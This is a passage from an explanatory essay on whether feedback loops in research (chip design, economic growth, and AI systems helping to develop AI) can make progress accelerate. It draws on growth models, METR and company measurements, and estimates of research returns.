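r = 1 / (θ + 0.2).

The chip figures therefore relate r to θ but do not determine either. The table shows four possibilities that fit the same history equally well. Its last column gives the doubling time chips would eventually have settled at if effort had grown just as fast but the tools had never improved.

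| Help from tools (θ) | r | k | Years to double without better tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 12 |

In every row k is below 1. If it had been 1 or more, growth would have sped up as effort rose. But k, the strength of the loop, could be anywhere from zero to just below 1, because the measured fall in research productivity already includes the effect of better tools. The 18-fold fall is what remained after computers had made researchers more effective.

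People who say that progress would have slowed sooner without computers may therefore be right. In this model, k is also the share of the growth rate that would eventually have disappeared without better tools. If k was 0.8, using computers to develop computers accounted for four-fifths of the growth rate but still did not make growth accelerate.

The fivefold gain from better chip design software and methods, over a period when transistor counts rose roughly 1,400-fold, gives a rough idea of θ. Since 1,400^0.22 is about 5, θ would be about 0.2 and k about one half. These values are only illustrative, because some of the gain came from programmers' new ideas rather than from faster chips, and much of the research behind Moore's law concerned manufacturing, where computers may have helped either more or less than in design.

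If computers took over all chip research, θ would rise to 1, and growth would accelerate if r was 5 or 2.5 in the table, but not if it was 1 or 0.83. So, for the same history, the less computers have helped so far, the more reason there is to expect full automation to make growth accelerate. If they have already helped a great deal, diminishing returns must be severe, or growth would have accelerated by now. This is one reason researchers try to estimate r for AI directly instead of using a figure from chips.

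Chan and colleagues point out that research effort in these figures includes equipment as well as people. Buying more computers therefore counts as effort, and θ should include only the improvement in what a given amount of money can buy. If a company added people but no equipment, r would be lower.

There was also a wider loop through sales, in which better chips found more buyers and chipmakers spent part of the income on research. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of link an economic feedback loop. Research effort rose by about 0.2% for every 1% rise in transistor counts. If better chips caused all of that increase, the wider loop had a k of exactly 1, enough to sustain steady growth but not to accelerate it. Bloom and colleagues think effort grew so fast because chips are useful almost everywhere, so progress was worth paying for even as it became more expensive. But an industry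 cannot increase its research effort by 7% a year forever when the population grows far more slowly.

### Is steady growth the right thing to expect?

The economist Brad DeLong (2017), in *Must-Read*, objected that Bloom and colleagues had no good reason to treat exponential growth as normal. He was commenting on an earlier draft, which put the rise in research effort at 25-fold instead of 18-fold. By his count, chip density had doubled 25 times, to over 30 million times its original level. He did not find it strange that the next doubling, which would add another 30 million times the original density, took 25 times as many researchers as the first.

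In absolute terms, research became much more productive. Transistor counts doubled every two years between 1971 and 2014, growing by a factor of about 3 million. Research effort grew by a factor of 18, so by the end researchers were adding roughly 160,000 times as many transistors per unit of effort. Bloom and colleagues partly accept this point, saying that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title for their paper.

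DeLong's objection is a good argument against the claim that ideas are getting harder to find, but it matters less for the question of acceleration, because the growth rate of chips did not rise. Percentage growth also seems to be a better measure of what people gain from better chips. Jones observes in *AI and Our Economic Future* that people have 100 million times as many transistors in their desktop computers as in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times more productive.

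Measuring research effort is also difficult. A reviewer on the blog Nintil noticed that Intel dominates the chip data, which also include companies such as Broadcom and Analog Devices that may never have made a record-setting processor. Intel increased its research spending 6.7-fold between 1996 and 2015, while its rival AMD increased its spending 2.4-fold and later caught up. Perhaps Intel became worse at research, and research itself didn't become harder. But AMD may also have needed a smaller increase because it could learn from Intel's work and had stopped making its own chips.

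To separate manufacturing from design, the reviewer then counted only research by TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips for other companies, and by its equipment suppliers. Their research effort still rose eightfold between 1995 and 2015, or more than 10% a year. Bloom and colleagues also found that effort rose only eightfold from 1971 to 2014 when they weighted each firm's spending by the share of its patents that concerned semiconductors, and 26-fold when they used a broader count. These alternatives change the 0.2 in the formula for r to 0.14 or 0.22, which changes the estimates but doesn't bring k to 1.

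The Nintil reviewer also asked why problems should get harder faster than tools get better. Physicists today attempt far more complex experiments than Marie Curie did, but they also have computers and better materials. The reviewer had no good explanation, and the growth equation does not provide one, since it allows θλ to be larger than β. Perhaps tools do sometimes improve faster than problems get harder, but only briefly, as may have happened when laboratories switched to new DNA sequencing machines. A field where this happened would advance quickly until it reached a limit or bottleneck, so a record covering several decades might show only a short spurt.

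### Growth over the very long run

Income per person in the United States has grown by roughly 2% a year for 150 years, according to Jones. Over that time Americans adopted electricity, computers and the internet. All three helped people do research, but the growth rate never rose for long.

Over a much longer period, growth does seem to have accelerated. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed that population and technology had driven each other's growth. For most of history, better technology mainly let the world feed more people, and more people had more ideas for improving technology. If each person is equally likely to have a useful idea, the population's growth rate should be proportional to its size, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If one doubling takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500, then 250, and any number of doublings would fit within 2,000 years.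 Growth cannot follow this pattern forever, but Kremer found that it fitted estimates of world population reasonably well until the twentieth century.

He also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. By about 1500, the largest region, made up of Europe, Asia and Africa, had the most advanced technology and the densest population, followed by the Americas, Australia and then Tasmania. This comparison does not depend on estimates of ancient growth, but it covers only a few regions, which also differed in climate, crops and animals.

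Robin Hanson described the same history in 2000 as a few periods of steady growth, separated by jumps to a faster rate. In his account, the world economy doubled roughly every quarter of a million years under hunting, every thousand years under farming, and every fifteen years or so under industry. In Kremer's view, by contrast, growth sped up gradually because of a feedback loop that was always running.

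In 2020 the researcher Ben Garfinkel questioned whether the data could show that growth accelerated smoothly. Estimates of population and output for most of history are largely guesswork. They are consistent with a gradual speed-up, but also with a long period of slow growth followed by one unusual event, the Industrial Revolution. Growth fairly certainly sped up overall, because modern growth rates could not have lasted for thousands of years without starting from an impossibly small economy. The shape of that speed-up, which is the main evidence for a continuous feedback loop, is far less certain.

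In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) think that Kremer's kind of model captures the main pattern despite these problems. The model also helps explain why growth stopped accelerating. As countries grew richer, people had fewer children, so extra output no longer brought a matching increase in the number of people with ideas. If this is right, the long acceleration depended on a feedback loop through population growth, and better research tools alone did not replace it.

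Erdil and Besiroglu argue that AI could restore the loop if it could do people's work. Using Bloom and colleagues' data, they estimate that 1% more research effort eventually raises American productivity by about 0.32%. That is well below 1%, so research alone would not make growth accelerate. But if the economy could use its output to buy AI workers as well as machines, 1% more output could buy 1% more of everything needed for production. This would raise output by 1%, and the added research would raise it by another 0.32%, for a total of about 1.32% per round. Even if shortages of land or energy reduced the gain from production to 0.7%, the total would still be above 1%. They put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, partly because regulation or other shortages could prevent it.

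### Why automation has not made growth explode

This argument requires AI to take over nearly all the work that people do. Past automation left many tasks to people, and Jones and Tonetti think this is why it brought steady rather than explosive growth (*Past Automation and Future A.I.*, 2026). Charles Jones is also one of Bloom's co-authors.

In their model, making anything requires many tasks, and doing more of one task is a poor substitute for doing another. A car factory with a perfect painting robot still needs somebody to install the seats. Jones and Tonetti call the tasks that hold back output "weak links". If machines became infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of all costs, output would be multiplied by

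(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

Here σ measures how easily one task can replace another. When σ is 0.5, the formula becomes 1 / (1 − s), the same as Brooks's for removing accidental difficulty. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, which makes bottlenecks worse. Software accounts for about 2% of the American economy, so unlimited free software would raise output by only about 1%. Perfect automation of a third of the economy, roughly half of what people are now paid to do, would raise output by a little under a fifth.

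These results depend heavily on σ. If it were 0.75, automating that third would more than triple output. But computers provide some evidence that σ is low. Their share of American business income rose to 4.3% around 2000 and then fell to 3.0%, although computing power kept growing enormously. If computers could easily replace other inputs, businesses would have spent a growing share of their money on them.

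The same model can explain why growth stayed steady while machines took over more work. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines improve at a task at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people do. But as a machine improves, its task takes up a smaller share of total costs, so further improvements matter less. Growth continues only because machines keep taking over new tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, but machines had kept improving at the old ones, the United States would have lost 87% of its later productivity growth. Agriculture would have lost 28%.

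The 87% estimate is fragile. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the important tasks in each industry and judge how far businesses had automated each one at different dates. If automation was only half as fast as ChatGPT judged, the estimated advantage of machines over people in private business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and the result largely disappears. With σ at 0.1 instead of 0.3, the loss is 57%, and with σ at 0.5 it is 134%, which would mean productivity had fallen. Jones and Tonetti describe the paper as preliminary. Their general explanation is more convincing than the percentage, because it also accounts for the falling share of income that goes to computers.

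When automation speeds up research in the model, it creates a feedback loop. Machines help people find new ideas, and those ideas make it worthwhile to automate more tasks. The strength of this loop is closely related to k and has the same threshold of 1.

| | If AI continues the pattern of American business | If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the loop | 0.95 | 2.06 |
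| Economic growth | Rises to 2.5% a year by 2075 | Above 6% a year by 2030 and nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Long-run result | Growth keeps rising slowly for centuries | Income becomes infinite around 2060 |

The infinite income is a mathematical result that real limits would prevent. If some essential tasks always need people, growth in both cases eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks.

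In the model's case based on American business, growth follows almost the same path for the next 75 years whether machines eventually take over all tasks or leave 3% of them to people. Several decades of steady growth are therefore weak evidence about whether growth will explode later. Even a feedback loop well above the threshold takes about forty years to produce an explosion in this model, because the last few tasks limit growth until machines can do them too.

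The main disagreement is over how soon that happens. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the gap between economists' forecasts and those of AI researchers to the weight economists give to weak links. Bayesian Investor (2026), in the blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth*, expects automation to come earlier than Jones and Tonetti assume, and so predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Past rates of automation can't settle this disagreement if AI can learn new tasks much faster than earlier machines could take them over.

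## Is AI that helps to develop AI a different case?

AI researchers who think an intelligence explosion is possible accept that older technologies had feedback loops too. Chan and colleagues give the example of computer chips, which run the tools that engineers use to design better chips. They argue that AI differs in how much of the work it could take over. Chip design software sped up some of the engineers' tasks and left the rest to people. AI systems could replace researchers on a growing share of tasks, so each improvement would speed up a larger part of the research. In the growth equation, θ, which represents the help from tools, would rise towards 1, compared with perhaps 0.2 for chips.

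Each round of the loop could also be much shorter. A company can use a better AI system in its own research almost immediately, whereas better chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction.

Chan and colleagues also estimate how many AI researchers one company could run. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. That is enough for about 20 million working days of research every day. The true number could be ten times higher or lower, and the calculation assumes that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than today's. Even the low estimate of 2 million is far more than the thousands of researchers that the leading companies employ.

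Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend the opposite view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes this view as the possibility that even human-level AI would have effects no larger than those of the internet or smartphones, and that societies would have time to adapt.

The history of compilers supports this view. Compilers automated nearly all the work that programming involved in the early 1950s, but programmers moved on to the work that remained, and there was no explosion in the pace of progress. If AI writes most of the code, researchers may likewise spend their time choosing problems, judging results and waiting for experiments.

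The disagreement is largely about whether researchers will always have such work to move to. A compiler could never decide what a program should do, however fast it became, but an AI system might also learn to choose problems and judge results. Compilers would then be a poor guide to what happens next.

### What AI does in AI research now

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, is an early example of an AI system that reduced the cost of developing its successors. It uses Google's Gemini models to write many versions of a program, runs and scores them, and builds on the best ones. One result, a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, recovers on average 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. Another made a routine used in training Gemini 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%.

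Gemini therefore helped to train later versions of Gemini, but a 1% saving adds little to the next round. Such savings are also limited. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a routine already using half of a processor's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

AI systems have since taken on much more varied work. Chan and colleagues report that the AI-written share of the code Anthropic approved rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. Anthropic also compared its models' research decisions with those of its researchers. Models from 2025 did better half of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026.

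OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar change. Before June 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's research organisation worked less in total than people did. In mid-August, they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a person worked. OpenAI says it now has an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

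A day of an agent's work isn't necessarily worth a day of a person's, because agents may spend it on failed attempts or on jobs that nobody would have paid a person to do. Agents also needed at least one human intervention in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. They do very little high-level planning, and people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. OpenAI expects progress to speed up less than these measures suggest, partly because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' effort.

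### Does doing more of the work speed up progress?

If AI did its 26% of Anthropic's work instantly and nothing else changed, the bottleneck formula implies that research would be 1 / (1 − 0.26) = 1.35 times as fast. The true gain could be larger, because AI also helps people with the other 74%. It could be smaller if people spend time correcting the AI's work, or if some of the 26% is extra work that people would otherwise have skipped.

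In early 2025, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial to measure how AI affects programmers' speed. Sixteen experienced programmers carried out 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. They took 19% longer with AI. They had expected it to save them 24% of the time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. METR (2025) reported that when it gave an AI agent a few of the same tasks, the agent's code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed a manual review.

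The slowdown result is out of date. Newer data from METR (2026) suggest that later AI systems do speed up programmers, but the same kind of trial can no longer measure by how much. Many programmers don't want to work without AI, so they decline to take part or hold back the tasks for which they would miss it most. AI helps less with the tasks that remain.

The programmers misjudged their own speed, which is still a reason to distrust surveys. Technical workers told METR in 2026 that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic's staff reported a roughly fourfold gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks Anthropic to publish the question it asked its staff and how long they spent answering. METR (2026) had already criticised another Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

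Counts of code don't rely on self-reports, but they are hard to interpret. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR calculates that if this code is as good and as concise as the old code, coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic gets done. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. It is also doubtful that the new code is as good, given how often reviewers rejected the agent's code in 2025.

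### How fast were Anthropic's models improving in 2026?

A more direct approach is to measure how quickly the models themselves improve. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) does this with internal data that outsiders had not seen before. A small team spent eleven weeks interviewing about fifteen employees and examining records of computing power, staffing and AI use, as well as test scores for unreleased Anthropic models.

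METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

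Unreleased models are important to this result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could conclude that progress jumped once, when Mythos appeared, and otherwise continued at its old rate. He thinks the internal models rule out that reading.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies. The difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to such tests than its competitors do.

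METR is confident that faster growth in training computing power does not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, although it thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR was able to disclose the removal.

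The finding also covers only tasks with clear goals, which Cunningham and colleagues explain could be a special case. Making an algorithm more efficient is one such task, so AI could keep getting better at it without improving as quickly at work that is harder to judge. This loop could speed up while its effect on the rest of the economy stayed small. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measurement is also becoming harder, even for public models.

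*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) draws a much stronger conclusion. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is a doubling of the fastest earlier pace, plausibly because of AI. Anthropic said on 10 November that it had met the threshold, but it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

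A doubled pace could come from a feedback loop that levels off or from one that keeps accelerating. If AI caused 80% of the rise in pace from 1 to 1.9, it raised the pace to about 1.7. A loop with a return per round, k, of about 0.4 could level off at that pace, since 1 / (1 − 0.4) is about 1.7. A loop with a k above 1 would pass that pace and keep accelerating.

### How much progress comes from algorithms?

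An AI company can improve its models by using more computing power or by finding algorithms that use it better. AI systems can help with algorithms right away, so the feedback loop matters more if algorithms account for more of the progress.

Genewein and colleagues give rough yearly growth rates for the whole field. Computing power per dollar grows 1.5-fold and spending on hardware 2.5-fold, which together make almost two doublings a year. Algorithmic efficiency, the reduction in the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance, grows about threefold, or 1.6 doublings. A more recent estimate is sixfold, or 2.6 doublings. Algorithms therefore account for 45% of the combined growth under the first estimate and 58% under the second.

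These shares are rough. Cunningham and colleagues note that outsiders have little data on the computing power used to train models since 2024. Overestimating that computing power would make its share too large and the share credited to algorithms too small.

Progress in algorithms also depends on computing power, because researchers need it to find and test improvements. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 10% of its research computing power for final training runs and 90% for experiments.

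### Estimates of r

If AI did all the research on AI software, growth would accelerate as long as r, the percentage by which 1% more research effort eventually improves the technology, was above 1. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r for three fields of AI research in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90% ranges start at 0.38, 0.73 and 1.07, so r could plausibly be below 1 in two of the three fields.

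Chan and colleagues work out what the central estimates would mean. Averaged over the three fields, λ, the return to added effort, is 1.40, and β, the strength of diminishing returns, is 1.01. When AI does all the research, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β), or A^0.39, where A is the quality of the software. Each doubling of A therefore makes growth 2^0.39, or 1.31, times as fast, and the next doubling takes only 76% as long. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take

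4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

By then, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today, so a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high, because it means twice as many researchers make 2.6 times as much progress. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) treats λ as at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of one another's work. If λ is 1 and r keeps its average value of about 1.4, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17. The explosion would still happen in the model, but its date depends on λ as well as r.

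Ho and Whitfill's estimate of r may be too high. They measured research effort by counting the people who wrote papers, during years when computing power was also growing quickly. Some of the progress they credited to researchers may have depended on the extra computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study in which algorithms improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest training runs but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If computing power stopped growing, new algorithms might help much less.

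Other omissions would make estimates of r too low. Most estimates leave out improvements that companies make after a model's main training, such as teaching it to use tools. They also treat better researchers as if they were more researchers, although many mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one brilliant one.

### What if experiments need more computing power?

Even if r is right, AI researchers could run short of computing power for experiments. Suppose that ideas and experiments matter equally, so that four times as many AI researchers with the same computing power produce only twice the research effort. That makes θ 0.5. Since k = θr, the central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 become

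0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 and 0.5 × 1.9 = 0.95,

so the loop would fall short of self-sustaining acceleration in all three fields. The one half is only an illustration, but any θ below about 0.53 gives the same result.

Better algorithms may not solve this problem. They let researchers run the same experiment with less computing power, but companies also use them to train more capable models. If experiments must grow in step with the largest models to be informative, the number of useful experiments a company can run doesn't increase.

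*Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, 2025) tries to measure how easily researchers and computing power can replace each other, using changes in their relative cost at AI companies. Chan and colleagues conclude from this limited evidence that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they have to. Researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and AI might improve those predictions. But a small experiment may not show what works at a much larger scale.

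Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could find out by giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing power, which would cost less if AI systems did the labour. A company could also ask its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues instead ask how much each gain in a model's abilities must help researchers for progress to accelerate by itself. Their approach doesn't assume that AI does all the research.

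They measure abilities by the Epoch Capabilities Index. Historically, an improvement of about 15% in algorithmic efficiency has raised a model's score by one point. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so they estimate that a lasting 1% increase in effort eventually raises efficiency by about 1%. If one extra point makes research 15% more productive, efficiency therefore eventually rises by another 15%, enough for the next point, and k is 1. If a point raises research productivity by more than 15%, progress accelerates.

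Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so in this model switching from one to the other would have to make the company's research 15% more productive. To see whether gains have been that large, Cunningham and colleagues start from February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Since then the score of Anthropic's models has risen by 16 points. If productivity also rose fourfold, as the company's staff reported, each point brought

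4^(1/16) − 1 ≈ 9%.

This gives a k of about 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If the true gain was twofold, each point brought only 4.4%, and k was about 0.3.

The threshold is also uncertain because it depends on how fast algorithms have been improving, and recent estimates are higher than the threefold rate used in the calculation. The table keeps the other assumptions the same.

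| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Productivity gain needed per point | k if each point brings 9% | k if each point brings 4.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 15% | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 6-fold | 9.4% | 0.96 | 0.5 |
| 10-fold | 7.3% | 1.2 | 0.6 |

Cunningham and colleagues list a tenfold yearly gain among the published estimates, and at that rate the staff's own figure would already put the loop above the threshold. That estimate covers the whole development of a model, while the threefold rate covers only pretraining, the first stage of training. But another estimate for the whole process is just 3.5-fold, and research effort may be growing faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. AI companies publish almost nothing about how they divide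 their research spending, so outsiders can't determine whether the loop is above the threshold.

The 9% is also an average over a period in which AI went from being little use to doing much of the work, so the latest points have probably brought more than the first ones. Cunningham and colleagues think the loop has been getting stronger and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. AI research differs from compilers at least in that its k seems to have been rising, whereas a compiler's k fell to zero after one round.

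### How short can a round become?

Chan and colleagues' projection requires each doubling to take less time than the last. The third takes 2.6 months and the ninth about two weeks, while training a leading model can take three months or more. A company could get around this by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training, or by using more efficient algorithms to train models faster, but nobody knows how much time either method can save.

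Ord examines this limit mathematically. Many models of an intelligence explosion lead to infinite capability at a fixed date, although Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this literally. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so capability can't become infinite by then, however large the gains. It could still grow faster than exponentially for a long time. Ord expects a very rapid phase to end when companies can't shorten the rounds any further.

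### Joining software and chips

More chips would let AI researchers run more experiments, so a shortage of computing power might be temporary. *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (2026), by Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin and two colleagues, examines what happens when improvements in one technology speed up research on another.

A simple case shows why this matters. Suppose AI does all the research on both software and chips. The number of AI researchers a company can run depends on its computing power multiplied by the efficiency of its software, so a 1% improvement in either gives 1% more researchers for both. If r is 0.7 for software and 0.5 for chips, those researchers eventually improve software by 0.7% and chips by 0.5%. Together these provide about 1.2% more researchers for the next round. Neither technology could sustain acceleration alone, but the joined loop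 has a k of

0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2.

Davidson and colleagues find that automating research in both fields fast enough could in principle cause an intelligence explosion, even if some tasks remain hard to automate. A low r for software alone therefore doesn't rule one out. The combined loop would be much slower, though, because manufacturing takes time and a company may have to wait for new factories and power supplies.

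AI companies also have to pay for chips. Better AI brings in revenue that they can spend on more chips, as chipmakers once spent their sales income on research. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but outside investors still provide most of the money the companies spend. For now, this part of the loop depends on what investors expect AI to earn later.
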